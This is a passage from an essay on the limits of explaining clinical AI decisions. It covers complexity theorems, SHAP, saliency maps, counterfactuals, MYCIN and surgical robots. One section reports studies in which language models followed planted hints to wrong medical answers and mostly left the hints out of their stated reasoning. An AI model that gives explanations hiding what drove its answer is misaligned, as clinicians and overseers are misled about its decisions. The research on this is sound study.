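A sum of eight terms overloaded these participants, although almost anyone would call it interpretable. They were members of the public doing a small paid task, and a specialist who works with the same model every week would presumably manage better. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that people will understand a model just because they can read it.

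Newer research puts less weight on a model's size. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that a simpler type of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, because understanding depends on the mental effort that the model's concepts demand. A linear model with convoluted inputs can be more opaque than a deep neural network. In medicine, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examined breast cancer software with explanations that ranged from none to very detailed, and reports that concise, visually clear explanations had the most potential to reduce mental load. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six ways of explaining a program's output and warns that high mental demands without adequate support may hinder performance.

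The limit also depends on how much time and help people have. Expert witnesses can spend months on one decision, write things down and divide up the work, so a court may be able to use a document that is too long to help a surgeon during an operation.

### What a faithful explanation must contain

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), a preprint, gives a mathematical version of the claim that a faithful explanation must carry as much information as the behaviour it explains. Rao measures information by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given behaviour. He treats an explanation as a second function that approximates the model's outputs and is simple enough for people to understand.

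Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its shortest program would also compute the model. The model's shortest program could then be no longer than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, so it is secure but does not show very much. The one input on which the explanation fails might be a pattern of random dots that no surgical camera will ever produce. The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest possible program, not with the network that the engineers built. For example, a network with a billion parameters that labels every image "cystic duct" has a perfectly faithful one-sentence explanation. There is no general method for calculating Kolmogorov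 complexity, so nobody can say how far a particular network is from its shortest form.

Rao also makes the stronger claim that, for random rules, whose yes or no answers follow no pattern, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong. That cannot be right as stated, because an explanation that contained three-quarters of the table and filled in the rest at random would get only about one answer in eight wrong. Rao's proof works for explanations shorter than about a sixth of the table, which is still a useful result, but it concerns random rules.

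A more practical difficulty is that Rao's definition does not allow an explanation to be incomplete. The explaining function has to give an output for every input, so it is wrong wherever it does not match the model. A person can explain only the part they understand. An engineer might say that the labelling network relies on the width of the duct in healthy tissue and that nobody knows what it relies on in inflamed tissue. If the claim about healthy tissue is accurate, that explanation is short and true but incomplete. The conclusion of the general argument should therefore allow for incomplete explanations as well as ones that are too long or partly false. An incomplete explanation is much the safest of the three, as long as whoever gives it admits where it stops. A surgeon who heard the engineer's explanation would know to take over when the tissue was inflamed.

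A simplified explanation can predict well without matching the model it is meant to explain, and it rarely comes with a warning about this. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reduced equations for financial decisions step by step to rules, scorecards and simple tallies. Some of the reduced versions could still classify cases well without reproducing the original model's decisions. The 36 people who rated the versions found the simpler ones easier, but that doesn't show that those versions describe the model accurately.

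### Whether complex systems compress less

A rule with ten yes-or-no inputs needs an answer for each of 1,024 combinations. Some rules can be stated in one line, such as "say yes if at least six inputs are yes", but most can't be shortened much. There are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible rules and far fewer short descriptions, so fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its full table of answers.

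This counting argument has little bearing on trained models, because developers don't pick a clinical model at random from all possible rules. Training finds patterns in examples, and behaviour that follows a pattern can be compressed.

A model's size is also a poor guide to how complicated its behaviour is. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) measured size by multiplying a model's number of rules by the average number of conditions per rule. Across the same ten datasets, two standard decision-tree learning methods produced models with average sizes of 229 and 1,069, while a method designed to keep models compact averaged 24. Some of that difference is probably redundancy, though the compact models may also behave differently.

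As a measure of complexity, the depth of a decision tree has a similar weakness. *How to train your model organism* (2026) checked how well a test on a single input could imitate the rules in trees of different depths. Deeper trees were harder to imitate on average, but depth alone did not capture how complex a rule was. The length of an explanation also reveals little about the model behind it. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) built readable stand-ins for random forests, which are models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. A stand-in for a forest that predicted numbers contained from three to 671 decisions, depending on the method and the test.

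Explanations probably do get longer as systems grow more complex, if "complex" means that a system does a wider range of things rather than that it has more parameters. A robot that clips only healthy, clearly visible ducts can follow a few rules. If it also has to handle inflammation, bleeding and unusual anatomy, it must treat more situations differently, and a faithful account of its behaviour has to include every one of those differences.

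The number of inputs can matter for the same reason. Rao considers models whose output changes gradually as their inputs change. One way to describe such a model is to divide each input's range into intervals and make a table with one output for each combination. With ten intervals per input, two inputs give 100 combinations, and ten inputs give ten billion. The table might need that many entries, but the best explanation may be much shorter. For example, a model that averages its ten inputs can be explained in one line.

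Real cases also cover only a small part of the possible range. Rao calculates that if patients who differ on 1,000 measurements really vary in only about ten independent ways, the length of an explanation depends on the ten and not on the 1,000. This is encouraging for routine gallbladder surgery, but less so for patients with rare anatomy, who depart from the usual pattern and may well be the ones the robot is most likely to injure.

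### One decision is easier than the whole model

A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row, with each answer determining the next question, has 1,048,576 possible endings. A person who spent ten seconds on each, eight hours a day, would need about a year to read them all. But any one decision rests on at most 20 answers. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures the complexity of a whole tree largely by its number of endings, but limits the complexity of one decision to the tree's depth, which is 20 here.

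A patient may need even fewer than 20 answers. To explain why the tree reached one ending rather than another, it is enough to identify the question where the two paths separate and its answer in the patient's data.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can reasonably inspect the whole of it at once and work out its output. The tree with a million endings is too large for that, but a patient person could still check any single decision it makes by hand. Someone asking about one result therefore doesn't need an explanation of the whole tree.

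Neural networks lack this property because their inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one input can depend on another. For example, a narrow duct might count as evidence for "cystic duct" in healthy tissue but not in swollen tissue. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and 100 inputs form 4,950. If inputs can also interact in threes, 100 inputs add 161,700 combinations.

In the tree, a decision depends only on the questions along its path. In a network, every part of the image can affect the score, and its effect can depend on all the other parts. A high-definition camera frame has about two million pixels, which form about two trillion pairs. Most of those pairs probably make no difference to the label, but nobody can tell in advance which ones do. A single decision may then depend on thousands of small influences, with no short list that explains it. This is also a problem for methods that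 give each input its own score.

Rao argues that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold for inputs close to the one in question. This is true for a small enough neighbourhood, where the output hardly changes and a single number describes it. But knowing that "the score stays near 0.72 for images almost identical to this one" would not help anyone understand why the robot clipped the duct. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof relies on a program that returns the right output for each small region, but it fails to count the space the program would need to store those outputs.

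### The cost of finding an explanation

Even a short explanation can be very hard to find. Computer scientists study this difficulty by asking how the time needed to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size. The approach comes from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks on several questions about individual decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) applies the approach to both individual decisions and whole models.

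They assumed every input and output is yes or no. In the table, "easy" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means every known method can take exponentially longer as the model grows, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
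| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the others are? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Does this particular set of inputs guarantee the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give a yes? | Easy | Hard to count exactly, easy to estimate | Hard even to estimate |

The smallest change that would reverse a decision is close to what people want from a contrastive explanation. For a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can find it by trying all of the roughly one million combinations. With 100 inputs there are about 10 to the power of 30 combinations, and a machine that checked a billion every second would take roughly 40 trillion years. Other methods can be much faster on many networks, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast on all of them.

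The results broadly support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. They do not show which of the two simpler models is better, because each does better on a different question. The answers along a tree's path always guarantee its decision, but some may be unnecessary, and finding the smallest set that still guarantees the decision is surprisingly hard, even for a tree.

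Barceló and colleagues then asked whether deeper networks are harder to explain than shallow ones. The usual categories of difficulty did not distinguish the two, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. A finer analysis showed that finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the output is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The result holds only if the networks' parameters have limited precision and an unproven assumption about the difficulty of certain problems is correct. It is some of the better formal evidence that explanation gets harder with complexity, but it applies only to this one question.

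All these results describe the worst case. A particular network, such as the one that labels ducts, may be far easier to analyse than the hardest network of its size. The results also measure how much work a computer must do to find an explanation, not how much work a person must do to understand it. A computer might find the smallest sufficient set of inputs in a second, but that set could contain 5,000 pixels. The results are also restricted to yes-or-no inputs. Engineers can encode any image as a long string of yes-or-no values, but the smallest change that reverses the label might then be a slight alteration to a few pixels, which no surgeon would accept as a reason. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they say that a better analysis would identify what makes models hard to interpret in practice.

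### Complexity beyond the single model

Clinical systems usually contain more than one model. The survey *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing et al., 2024) divides the working part of an autonomous system into perception, localisation, prediction, decision and action. Suppose engineers can correctly explain what each of these five components did 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will explain all five correctly only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

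Independence is a strong assumption. If the explanations tend to fail on the same difficult cases, the figure could be as high as 90%, and if they always fail on different cases, it falls to 50%. Investigators may not need all five explanations. When a record shows that perception produced a false result and the later parts handled it as designed, they mainly need an explanation of perception. Chains are hardest to explain when several parts each contribute a small error that would not have caused harm alone.

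Long sequences of decisions are also hard to explain. A robot that picks a new movement ten times a second makes 27,000 decisions in a 45-minute operation, and each one changes the situation for the next.

This could easily matter in the bile duct case. Suppose the robot pulled the gallbladder upwards four minutes before the clip to get a better view. The pull dragged the common bile duct out of its normal position and into line with the cystic duct, which made the camera image misleading. A perfect explanation of the last decision would show that the labelling network relied on the duct's position, but not that the robot itself had moved the duct about 2,400 decisions earlier. The engineers would then need to know why the policy had pulled so hard, which could depend on something even earlier.

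Most of those 2,400 decisions would be irrelevant, and the difficulty is finding the few that mattered. The moment of injury may be a poor place to start. An investigator would probably do better to look for the first point where a competent surgeon would have acted differently. A surgeon reviewing the video might spot the excessive pull within minutes, without understanding either network.

If a system continues to learn after deployment, the explanation must also match the version that made the decision. The National Engineering Policy Centre warns that learning in use makes a system harder to validate and verify, especially when its surroundings are also unpredictable. It would also complicate any later inquiry. If an insulin pump adjusted its own parameters every night, the parameters that produced an overdose on Monday might no longer exist by the time anyone investigated. Even with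 a saved copy, the engineers would have to explain which past data had changed the parameters and why. Locking the parameters avoids these problems, but the system then cannot adapt to its patient.

When several agents work together, each can behave sensibly while the group makes a mistake. Suppose one agent takes a patient's medical history, a second chooses a medicine and a third checks the choice against the patient's allergies. The patient mentions a rash after taking penicillin as a child, and the first agent summarises this as "no serious allergies". The second then prescribes penicillin, and the third finds no conflict. Explaining the second agent's choice would be easy but wouldn't reveal the error, because the summary left out the rash. The number of handovers to check can also grow quickly, since three agents have three possible pairs and ten have 45. Different companies may own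 the agents.

Clinicians add to the complexity by changing their behaviour in response to the machine. Kong and colleagues list complacency, excessive trust and loss of situational awareness among the expected effects of working alongside automation. For example, pharmacists might at first catch most of the mistakes made by a program that renews prescriptions. Because few patients come to harm, the pharmacists might begin to trust the program and check less carefully. More patients would then be harmed, and an investigator who examined only the program would find no change in it to explain the increase.

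### Explaining at a higher level

People often explain complicated things without describing every part. A mechanic can say that a tyre burst because the pressure was too high without giving the positions of the air molecules, and a doctor can explain a fever by an infection without tracing each white blood cell. Engineers understand many systems that are too large for anyone to read in full in the same way. If neural networks can also be explained this way, their billions of parameters need not be a greater obstacle than billions of molecules. This is a good objection to the general argument that explanation gets harder as systems grow more complex.

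*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) gives an example from Seaquest, a submarine video game. An earlier method described a policy for the game action by action, which took 16 rules and an average of almost 24 checks per decision. The new method describes only how the program chooses between skills, each of which covers a series of actions. It needs two to four rules and at most three checks per decision. However, these counts exclude the skills themselves, which are neural networks. If one skill were surfacing for air, the rules could explain why the submarine went up at that moment but not why it hit something on the way.

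A higher-level description can still be a completely faithful answer to a particular question, but it must meet two conditions. Every situation it groups together must lead to the behaviour in question, whatever the other details, and changing the thing it names must change the behaviour in the way the description implies. Pressure meets both for the tyre. Any arrangement of molecules that produced the same pressure would have burst it, and lower pressure would have left it intact.

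One explanation might be that the robot clipped the duct because the first network had labelled it "cystic duct". Engineers can test this by rerunning the policy on the recorded images with the label switched. The explanation is faithful if the policy then does not clip the duct, and if it clips whenever the label and score stay the same. The explanation would fail this test if the policy also received the raw camera image and would have clipped the duct regardless of the label.

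Saying that the network chose the label because the duct looked narrow is riskier. Engineers could widen the duct in the image and see whether the label changes. If it stays the same, narrowness was not the reason, even if that explanation sounded sensible to a surgeon. A network may also group images by some mixture of colour, texture and position that has no clinical name. A faithful high-level description would then need terms that no surgeon uses. The six-second delay that Lage and colleagues measured for each new concept suggests that learning those terms would be slow.

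The main weakness of high-level explanations is that they tend to fail in the cases people most want explained. "The robot identifies the cystic duct and clips it" may accurately describe thousands of operations, but it is false of the one that injured a patient. To explain that exception, investigators have to go down at least one level, though not always as far as the network's parameters. It might be enough to discover that the network often confuses the cystic duct with the common bile duct when the tissue is inflamed. Investigators could report that in a few lines, and the hospital could use it to decide which patients the robot should not operate on.

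### How far the argument reaches

The general argument shows that some systems are too complex for anyone to explain everything they do both briefly and faithfully. This matters most to regulators and manufacturers, who have to think about patients the robot has not yet treated. Rao concludes that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. That follows if "unrestricted" means complexity without limit and the explanations have to cover every possible input. A regulator can avoid the dilemma by restricting the robot to a narrower range of operations, or by accepting an explanation that openly leaves some cases out and forbidding the robot to act in them.

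Nobody can tell from this argument which clinical systems are past the limit, because the shortest description of a working surgical network cannot be calculated and the experiments on people used at most ten rules and eight inputs. The argument is also no reason to think that a hospital needs an opaque model to get accurate results, which is a separate dispute.

The argument does not remove anyone's duty to explain a single injury. Some questions about one decision, such as why the image of this duct scored 0.72, may be as hard to answer as questions about the whole network. Others, such as why the company set the robot's stopping threshold at 0.70, stay easy however large the network becomes.

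## Methods of explaining a decision, and where each fails

An engineer trying to find out why a network gave a duct a score of 0.72 can choose from several methods. Most are post hoc, meaning that a separate program explains an opaque model's output after the model has produced it. These programs are popular because engineers can attach them to almost any existing model, but their explanations can look sensible and still be wrong about how the model produced its output. The alternative is to build a system that people can understand directly, which takes more work and may not be possible for everything a surgical robot does.

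### Dividing the credit among the inputs

*Feature attribution* scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. *EIS IV*, an Alignment Forum post about this line of research, notes that some people treat "explainability" as roughly a synonym for it. The best-known version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the members and its prediction as the winnings.

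A hypothetical program predicts a patient's risk of septic shock from blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. With normal values in place of both of the patient's measurements, it predicts a risk of 10%. It predicts 30% with only the patient's lactate, 20% with only the patient's blood pressure, and 60% with both. If lactate is added first, it raises the predicted risk by 20 percentage points, and blood pressure then raises it by 30. If blood pressure is added first, it raises the risk by 10 points, and lactate then raises it by 40. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders, so lactate gets 30 points and blood pressure gets 20, which together account for the whole rise from 10% to 60%.

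SHAP fills in the patient's values one at a time and scores each by how much it changes the model's output, averaged over every possible order. The scores depend on which values stand in for those not yet filled in. These usually come from other patients, so a slightly raised lactate might score high in a comparison with healthy volunteers and zero in a comparison with patients in intensive care. The number of orders also grows very fast with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so the software has to estimate the average or use a shortcut.

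A more serious problem is that averaging hides how the inputs interact. In the example, 20 of the 50 points appear only when both measurements are abnormal, and Shapley's rule splits those 20 equally between them. The table compares this program (A) with another (B) that simply adds the two effects.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither input | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with lactate alone | 30% | 40% |
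| Risk with blood pressure alone | 20% | 30% |
| Risk with both | 60% | 60% |
| Points credited to lactate | 30 | 30 |
| Points credited to blood pressure | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a doctor wants to know how far the predicted risk would fall if the patient's blood pressure returned to normal. In program A it would fall by 30 points, to 30%, and in program B by 20 points, to 40%. The scores are identical, so the doctor cannot tell from them which drop to expect.

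*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves that this kind of failure is general. The theorems cover any method that is *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, as the 30 and 20 points do. If a model is the sum of two others, a linear method's scores for it are the sums of the scores for those two. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties. For any moderately flexible class of models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing when people use their scores to infer how a model behaves.

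To see why, suppose a program uses only lactate and gives a patient a risk of 30%, compared with a baseline of 10%. Completeness requires lactate's score to be 20 percentage points whether the predicted risk is rising or falling at the patient's lactate level, so the score can't show whether a little more lactate would raise the prediction. Linearity extends this to many inputs, roughly because a mathematician can add a component to the model that reverses its behaviour near this patient but leaves all the scores unchanged.

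The theorems show only that these methods can fail. The scores are right for a model that just adds up its inputs, like program B, but nobody can tell from the scores whether they come from such a model. In experiments that included image data, Bilodeau and colleagues got results close to chance. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it repeatedly with changed inputs. One more run would have answered the doctor's question about blood pressure.

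Feature attribution is probably most useful to the manufacturer, whose engineers have good reason to investigate if an X-ray machine's serial number gets a high score. A low score would not prove that the model ignores the serial number. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods like SHAP show which inputs had the most influence but not what the model has learned about them. A patient told that lactate scored 30 points would hardly know what to ask next.

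### Heat maps

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A list of pixel scores would be useless because a single pixel means little to a person. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Others work with larger regions and produce a smoother, coarser patch.

In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues tested eight of these methods on chest X-rays in which radiologists had marked collapsed lungs or pneumonia. They scored how well the bright area of each map matched the radiologists' marks, with 1 as a perfect match. For collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network built to outline the collapse scored 0.404. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network built to locate it scored 0.596.

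A map can be faithful and still match poorly, because the network may have used the wrong part of the image. The Mount Sinai model relied on traces of the X-ray machine, so a faithful map of its decisions would have scored badly. Arun and colleagues avoided this problem with another test, in which they replaced the network's trained parameters with random ones. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change completely. Five of the eight methods failed this test on the collapsed-lung images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images. If a map barely changes when the network stops working, it probably shows edges and shapes in the X-ray and very little about the decision.

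Even a faithful saliency map shows only which parts of an image the network used. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky, for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much like the map for "transverse flute". In the bile duct case, a bright patch over the common bile duct would show the surgeon that the network had used that part of the image, but not whether it had relied on the duct's width, colour or reflections. The map might also look the same if the label were correct. A map helps most when the bright patch is somewhere absurd, such as on an instrument, because a surgeon might notice that in a few seconds.

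### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. This suits the way people ask why, since they want to know why one decision was made rather than another. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by making the change and running the model again. Suppose program A raises an alarm whenever the risk reaches 50%. An explanation of one alarm could be that it would not have been raised if the patient's blood pressure had been normal, because the risk would have been 30%.

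There would also have been no alarm if the lactate had been normal, because the risk would have been 20%. If the alarm was false, the counterfactual about blood pressure might lead an investigator to a badly fitted cuff, and the one about lactate to a mix-up in the laboratory. Both counterfactuals are true, but an investigator who stopped at either could miss the actual fault.

The choice between true counterfactuals matters more when the person giving the explanation has something to lose. All of these could be true of the clipped duct:

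- The robot would not have clipped it if the duct had been a millimetre wider.
- The robot would not have clipped it if there had been less glare on the camera.
- The robot would not have clipped it if it had pulled the gallbladder less hard.
- The robot would have stopped if the company had set the threshold at 0.75.

A manufacturer could truthfully tell the hospital only about the width of the duct, which would draw attention to the patient's anatomy and away from the threshold, which the company chose. A hospital review should therefore ask for several counterfactuals and specify some of the changes to test.

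Counterfactuals can also miss causes. A third program might sound the alarm for either high lactate or low blood pressure alone. If a patient had both, correcting only one would not stop the alarm, so a search for a single change would find no cause.

Very similar cases can get opposite counterfactuals. Suppose a robot calls the surgeon only for ducts between 4 and 6 mm wide, because its developers think narrower and wider ones are easy to identify. The smallest change that would have avoided the call is a narrower duct if the duct is 4.9 mm wide, but a wider duct if it is 5.1 mm. For models like this one, any method that always gives a change that works must sometimes give very different answers for almost identical cases.

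Finally, a counterfactual describes the model, not the patient's body. A drug that lowered lactate without treating the infection would stop program A's alarm and leave the patient just as ill. When a patient asks whether somebody could have prevented an injury, a model's counterfactuals can show this only if the model has the causes right.

### Reasons that a language model gives

A language model can answer in words when asked why it made a decision. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand, but they are text generated by the same model, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the answer.

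Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and its reasoning. The researchers then removed one reasoning step at a time and ran the model again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. The evidence for this second finding is weak, because each model had originally got only 8 to 14 questions wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly after the removals.

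Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. When an explanation left out the hint, the reader got a medical argument for an answer that had mostly come from the hint.

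Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 exam questions to six models, most of them smaller or older. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed these concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, with a rate of 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited.

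Bolla and colleagues call the gap between right and wrong answers a paradox and suggest that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and rationalise it afterwards. A simpler explanation is that an easy question often mentions several signs of the same disease, so removing one leaves enough for the diagnosis even if the model used them all. Chance could also account for some of the changes. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs with nothing removed, so it could easily have changed its answer after 28% of removals by chance alone. It is also unclear what the researchers removed in some cases, because two of the concepts in their worked example are conclusions the model drew, not facts in the question. Removal tests show whether a model could have reached its answer without a stated reason, but not whether it used that reason.

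Tests with hints don't have this weakness, and other such tests have given similar results. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. MedOmni-45°, a 2025 medical benchmark described by Afolabi and colleagues, tested models under seven hint conditions, and none balanced safety and performance well.

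Some researchers disagree about what these tests show. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the counterargument that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be right if the steps it does contain also influenced the answer. The explanation would then be incomplete but not false. In a clinic, though, the omission could matter a great deal, because the hint might be a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis.

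*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers judge clinical reasoning by these models. It found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal workings. Newer models may be more faithful, but until clinical tests show that they are, an investigator should treat their stated reasons as leads to check rather than as evidence of what caused a decision.

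A stated reason can be a good argument for an answer even if it had no effect on that answer. If a program refuses to renew a prescription and its output cites a drug allergy, a pharmacist can look up the allergy and decide whether the refusal was sensible. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians judge whether a model's answer was right. But an investigator needs to know why the program refused the prescription, and a sound argument for refusing it does not show that.

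### Systems built to be readable

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, could explain its advice without any post hoc method. It advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, using several hundred if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. One rule was roughly that if a patient had a primary blood infection, the culture came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then there was some evidence that the bacteria were *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion, searching for rules that could establish it and prompting the doctor for any missing facts.

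A doctor who did not see why MYCIN was asking a question could type WHY, and the system would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again brought up the larger goal behind that rule. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. These answers were faithful because they showed the rules that had produced the advice. The advice was also good for its time. In a 1979 evaluation on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five specialists on the Stanford faculty.

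MYCIN could not explain its own rules. One rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. MYCIN could display this rule, but the program did not contain the reason for it, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. William Clancey, who later tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, found that they often left out such reasons. A doctor could therefore get an explanation of a decision from MYCIN, but had to ask the people who wrote the rules to justify them.

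In *Design for Interpretability*, Fiazza and Fiorini (2021) want engineers to make surgical robots interpretable from the start. They would allow opaque models during development but not in the finished robot, and would restrict neural networks to combining operations that people can understand. They also suggest specifying interactions between the surgeon and the robot as *assume-guarantee contracts*. For example, a contract could guarantee that the robot clips only ducts narrower than 5 mm, assuming the surgeon keeps the camera lens clean. If the robot clipped a wider duct while the lens was clean, the developers and the officials who certified it would share the responsibility. If the lens was dirty, the surgeon would have to answer for that.

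Under this arrangement, the surgeon would have less to answer for than in the bile duct case. Fiazza and Fiorini argue that a surgeon should have to correct decisions assigned to the machine only when they visibly break the contract, because the surgeon often lacks the data to judge them. They add that people cannot stay alert while passively watching a machine for hours, so the robot should monitor itself and call for the surgeon's attention at particular moments. Before certifying the robot, officials would check that people can know in advance what it will do after any given error, and that a method based on medical knowledge can test any conclusion it draws from data.

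The paper states principles but does not test them on a robot. Its main weakness is that a readable contract does not make the robot's perception readable. Anyone can understand "narrower than 5 mm", but the robot has to find the right duct in a camera image before measuring it, and that step failed in the bile duct case.

Fiorini's group has also worked on planners that use logic. In 2020, Michele Ginesi and colleagues had a surgical robot move coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour, a standard training exercise. In such a planner, engineers write rules about which actions are possible. For example, an arm can pick up a ring only if its gripper is open and the ring is within reach. A program called a solver then finds a sequence of actions that satisfies every rule. An engineer can see why the robot moved the red ring first and which rule prevented it from starting with the blue one.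 If a ring falls, the solver can make a new plan from the new facts.

Rings have fixed shapes and colours, whereas tissue varies from patient to patient and changes shape when an instrument pulls it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SRT-H* that this variety and the length and delicacy of real operations make surgery difficult for logic-based methods. STAR, an earlier robot from the laboratory of Axel Krieger, who also worked on SRT-H, operated on a live pig in 2022. According to The Robot Report, it followed a predetermined plan and needed specially marked tissue and tightly controlled surroundings.

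### Whether opaque models are necessary

In an influential 2019 article, Rudin urged people to stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. Developers often defend opaque models by claiming that interpretable ones are less accurate.

1. A post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original.
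2. If an explanation is sometimes wrong, people cannot know when to trust it.
3. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, a readable model can usually be about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. So developers should not use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well.

The first premise, like Rao's theorem, is about the whole model, so it does not rule out explaining a single injury. But the impossibility theorems show that the popular methods of explaining single decisions are unreliable for other reasons, so Rudin's conclusion may still hold.

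The third premise matters most. Rudin defends it by arguing that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Clinical studies mostly support her. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted inputs. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning was no more accurate on average.

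A readable model can also expose its own dangerous mistakes before anyone relies on them. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable pneumonia model that had learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A program that used the pattern to send these patients home could have killed some of them. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see the problem and correct it.

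Rudin's case is weakest for images and motion. Nobody has managed to write a short list of rules that reliably finds the cystic duct in the pixels of an image. Rudin and colleagues have tried to solve this with networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts of earlier photographs. Their network identified bird species about as accurately as some opaque networks. A similar network for surgery could show the surgeon an earlier duct and mark the part it had matched. But the network's measure of similarity could depend on lighting or texture when the surgeon assumes it depends on shape.

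Movements are even harder to explain, because people have no words for most small ones. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that a learned policy completed an appendectomy in three of four live rabbits. The policy ran five times a second and controlled the instruments, including an electric cutting tool, for 15 to 34 seconds per animal, so it made up to about 170 decisions in each. It seems unlikely that anyone could give a clinical reason for every one, and a human surgeon probably couldn't do so for their own movements.

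In the fourth rabbit, a separate controller stopped the robot before the policy could act, because an arm had started in a bad position and risked exceeding its joint limits. Another rule would have stopped the robot if an instrument had strayed more than 5 mm from its pivot point, though the largest error that day was 0.84 mm. Fixed limits like these make every stop easy to explain, but they do not explain what an opaque policy does within them.

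Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to use an opaque model in many systems that calculate doses or renew prescriptions from a few measurements. It is a much stronger reason in a robot that has to recognise tissue and move through it.

### Instructions inside a surgical robot

SRT-H, the research robot that worked on pig gallbladders, has two opaque networks, and the upper one directs the lower one in plain English. The upper network, called the planner, receives the camera's five latest frames every three seconds, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It produces an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube", a correction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a yes-or-no flag that determines which of the two goes to the lower network. The lower network combines those words with images from the main camera and the robot's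 wrist cameras to produce about two seconds of movement.

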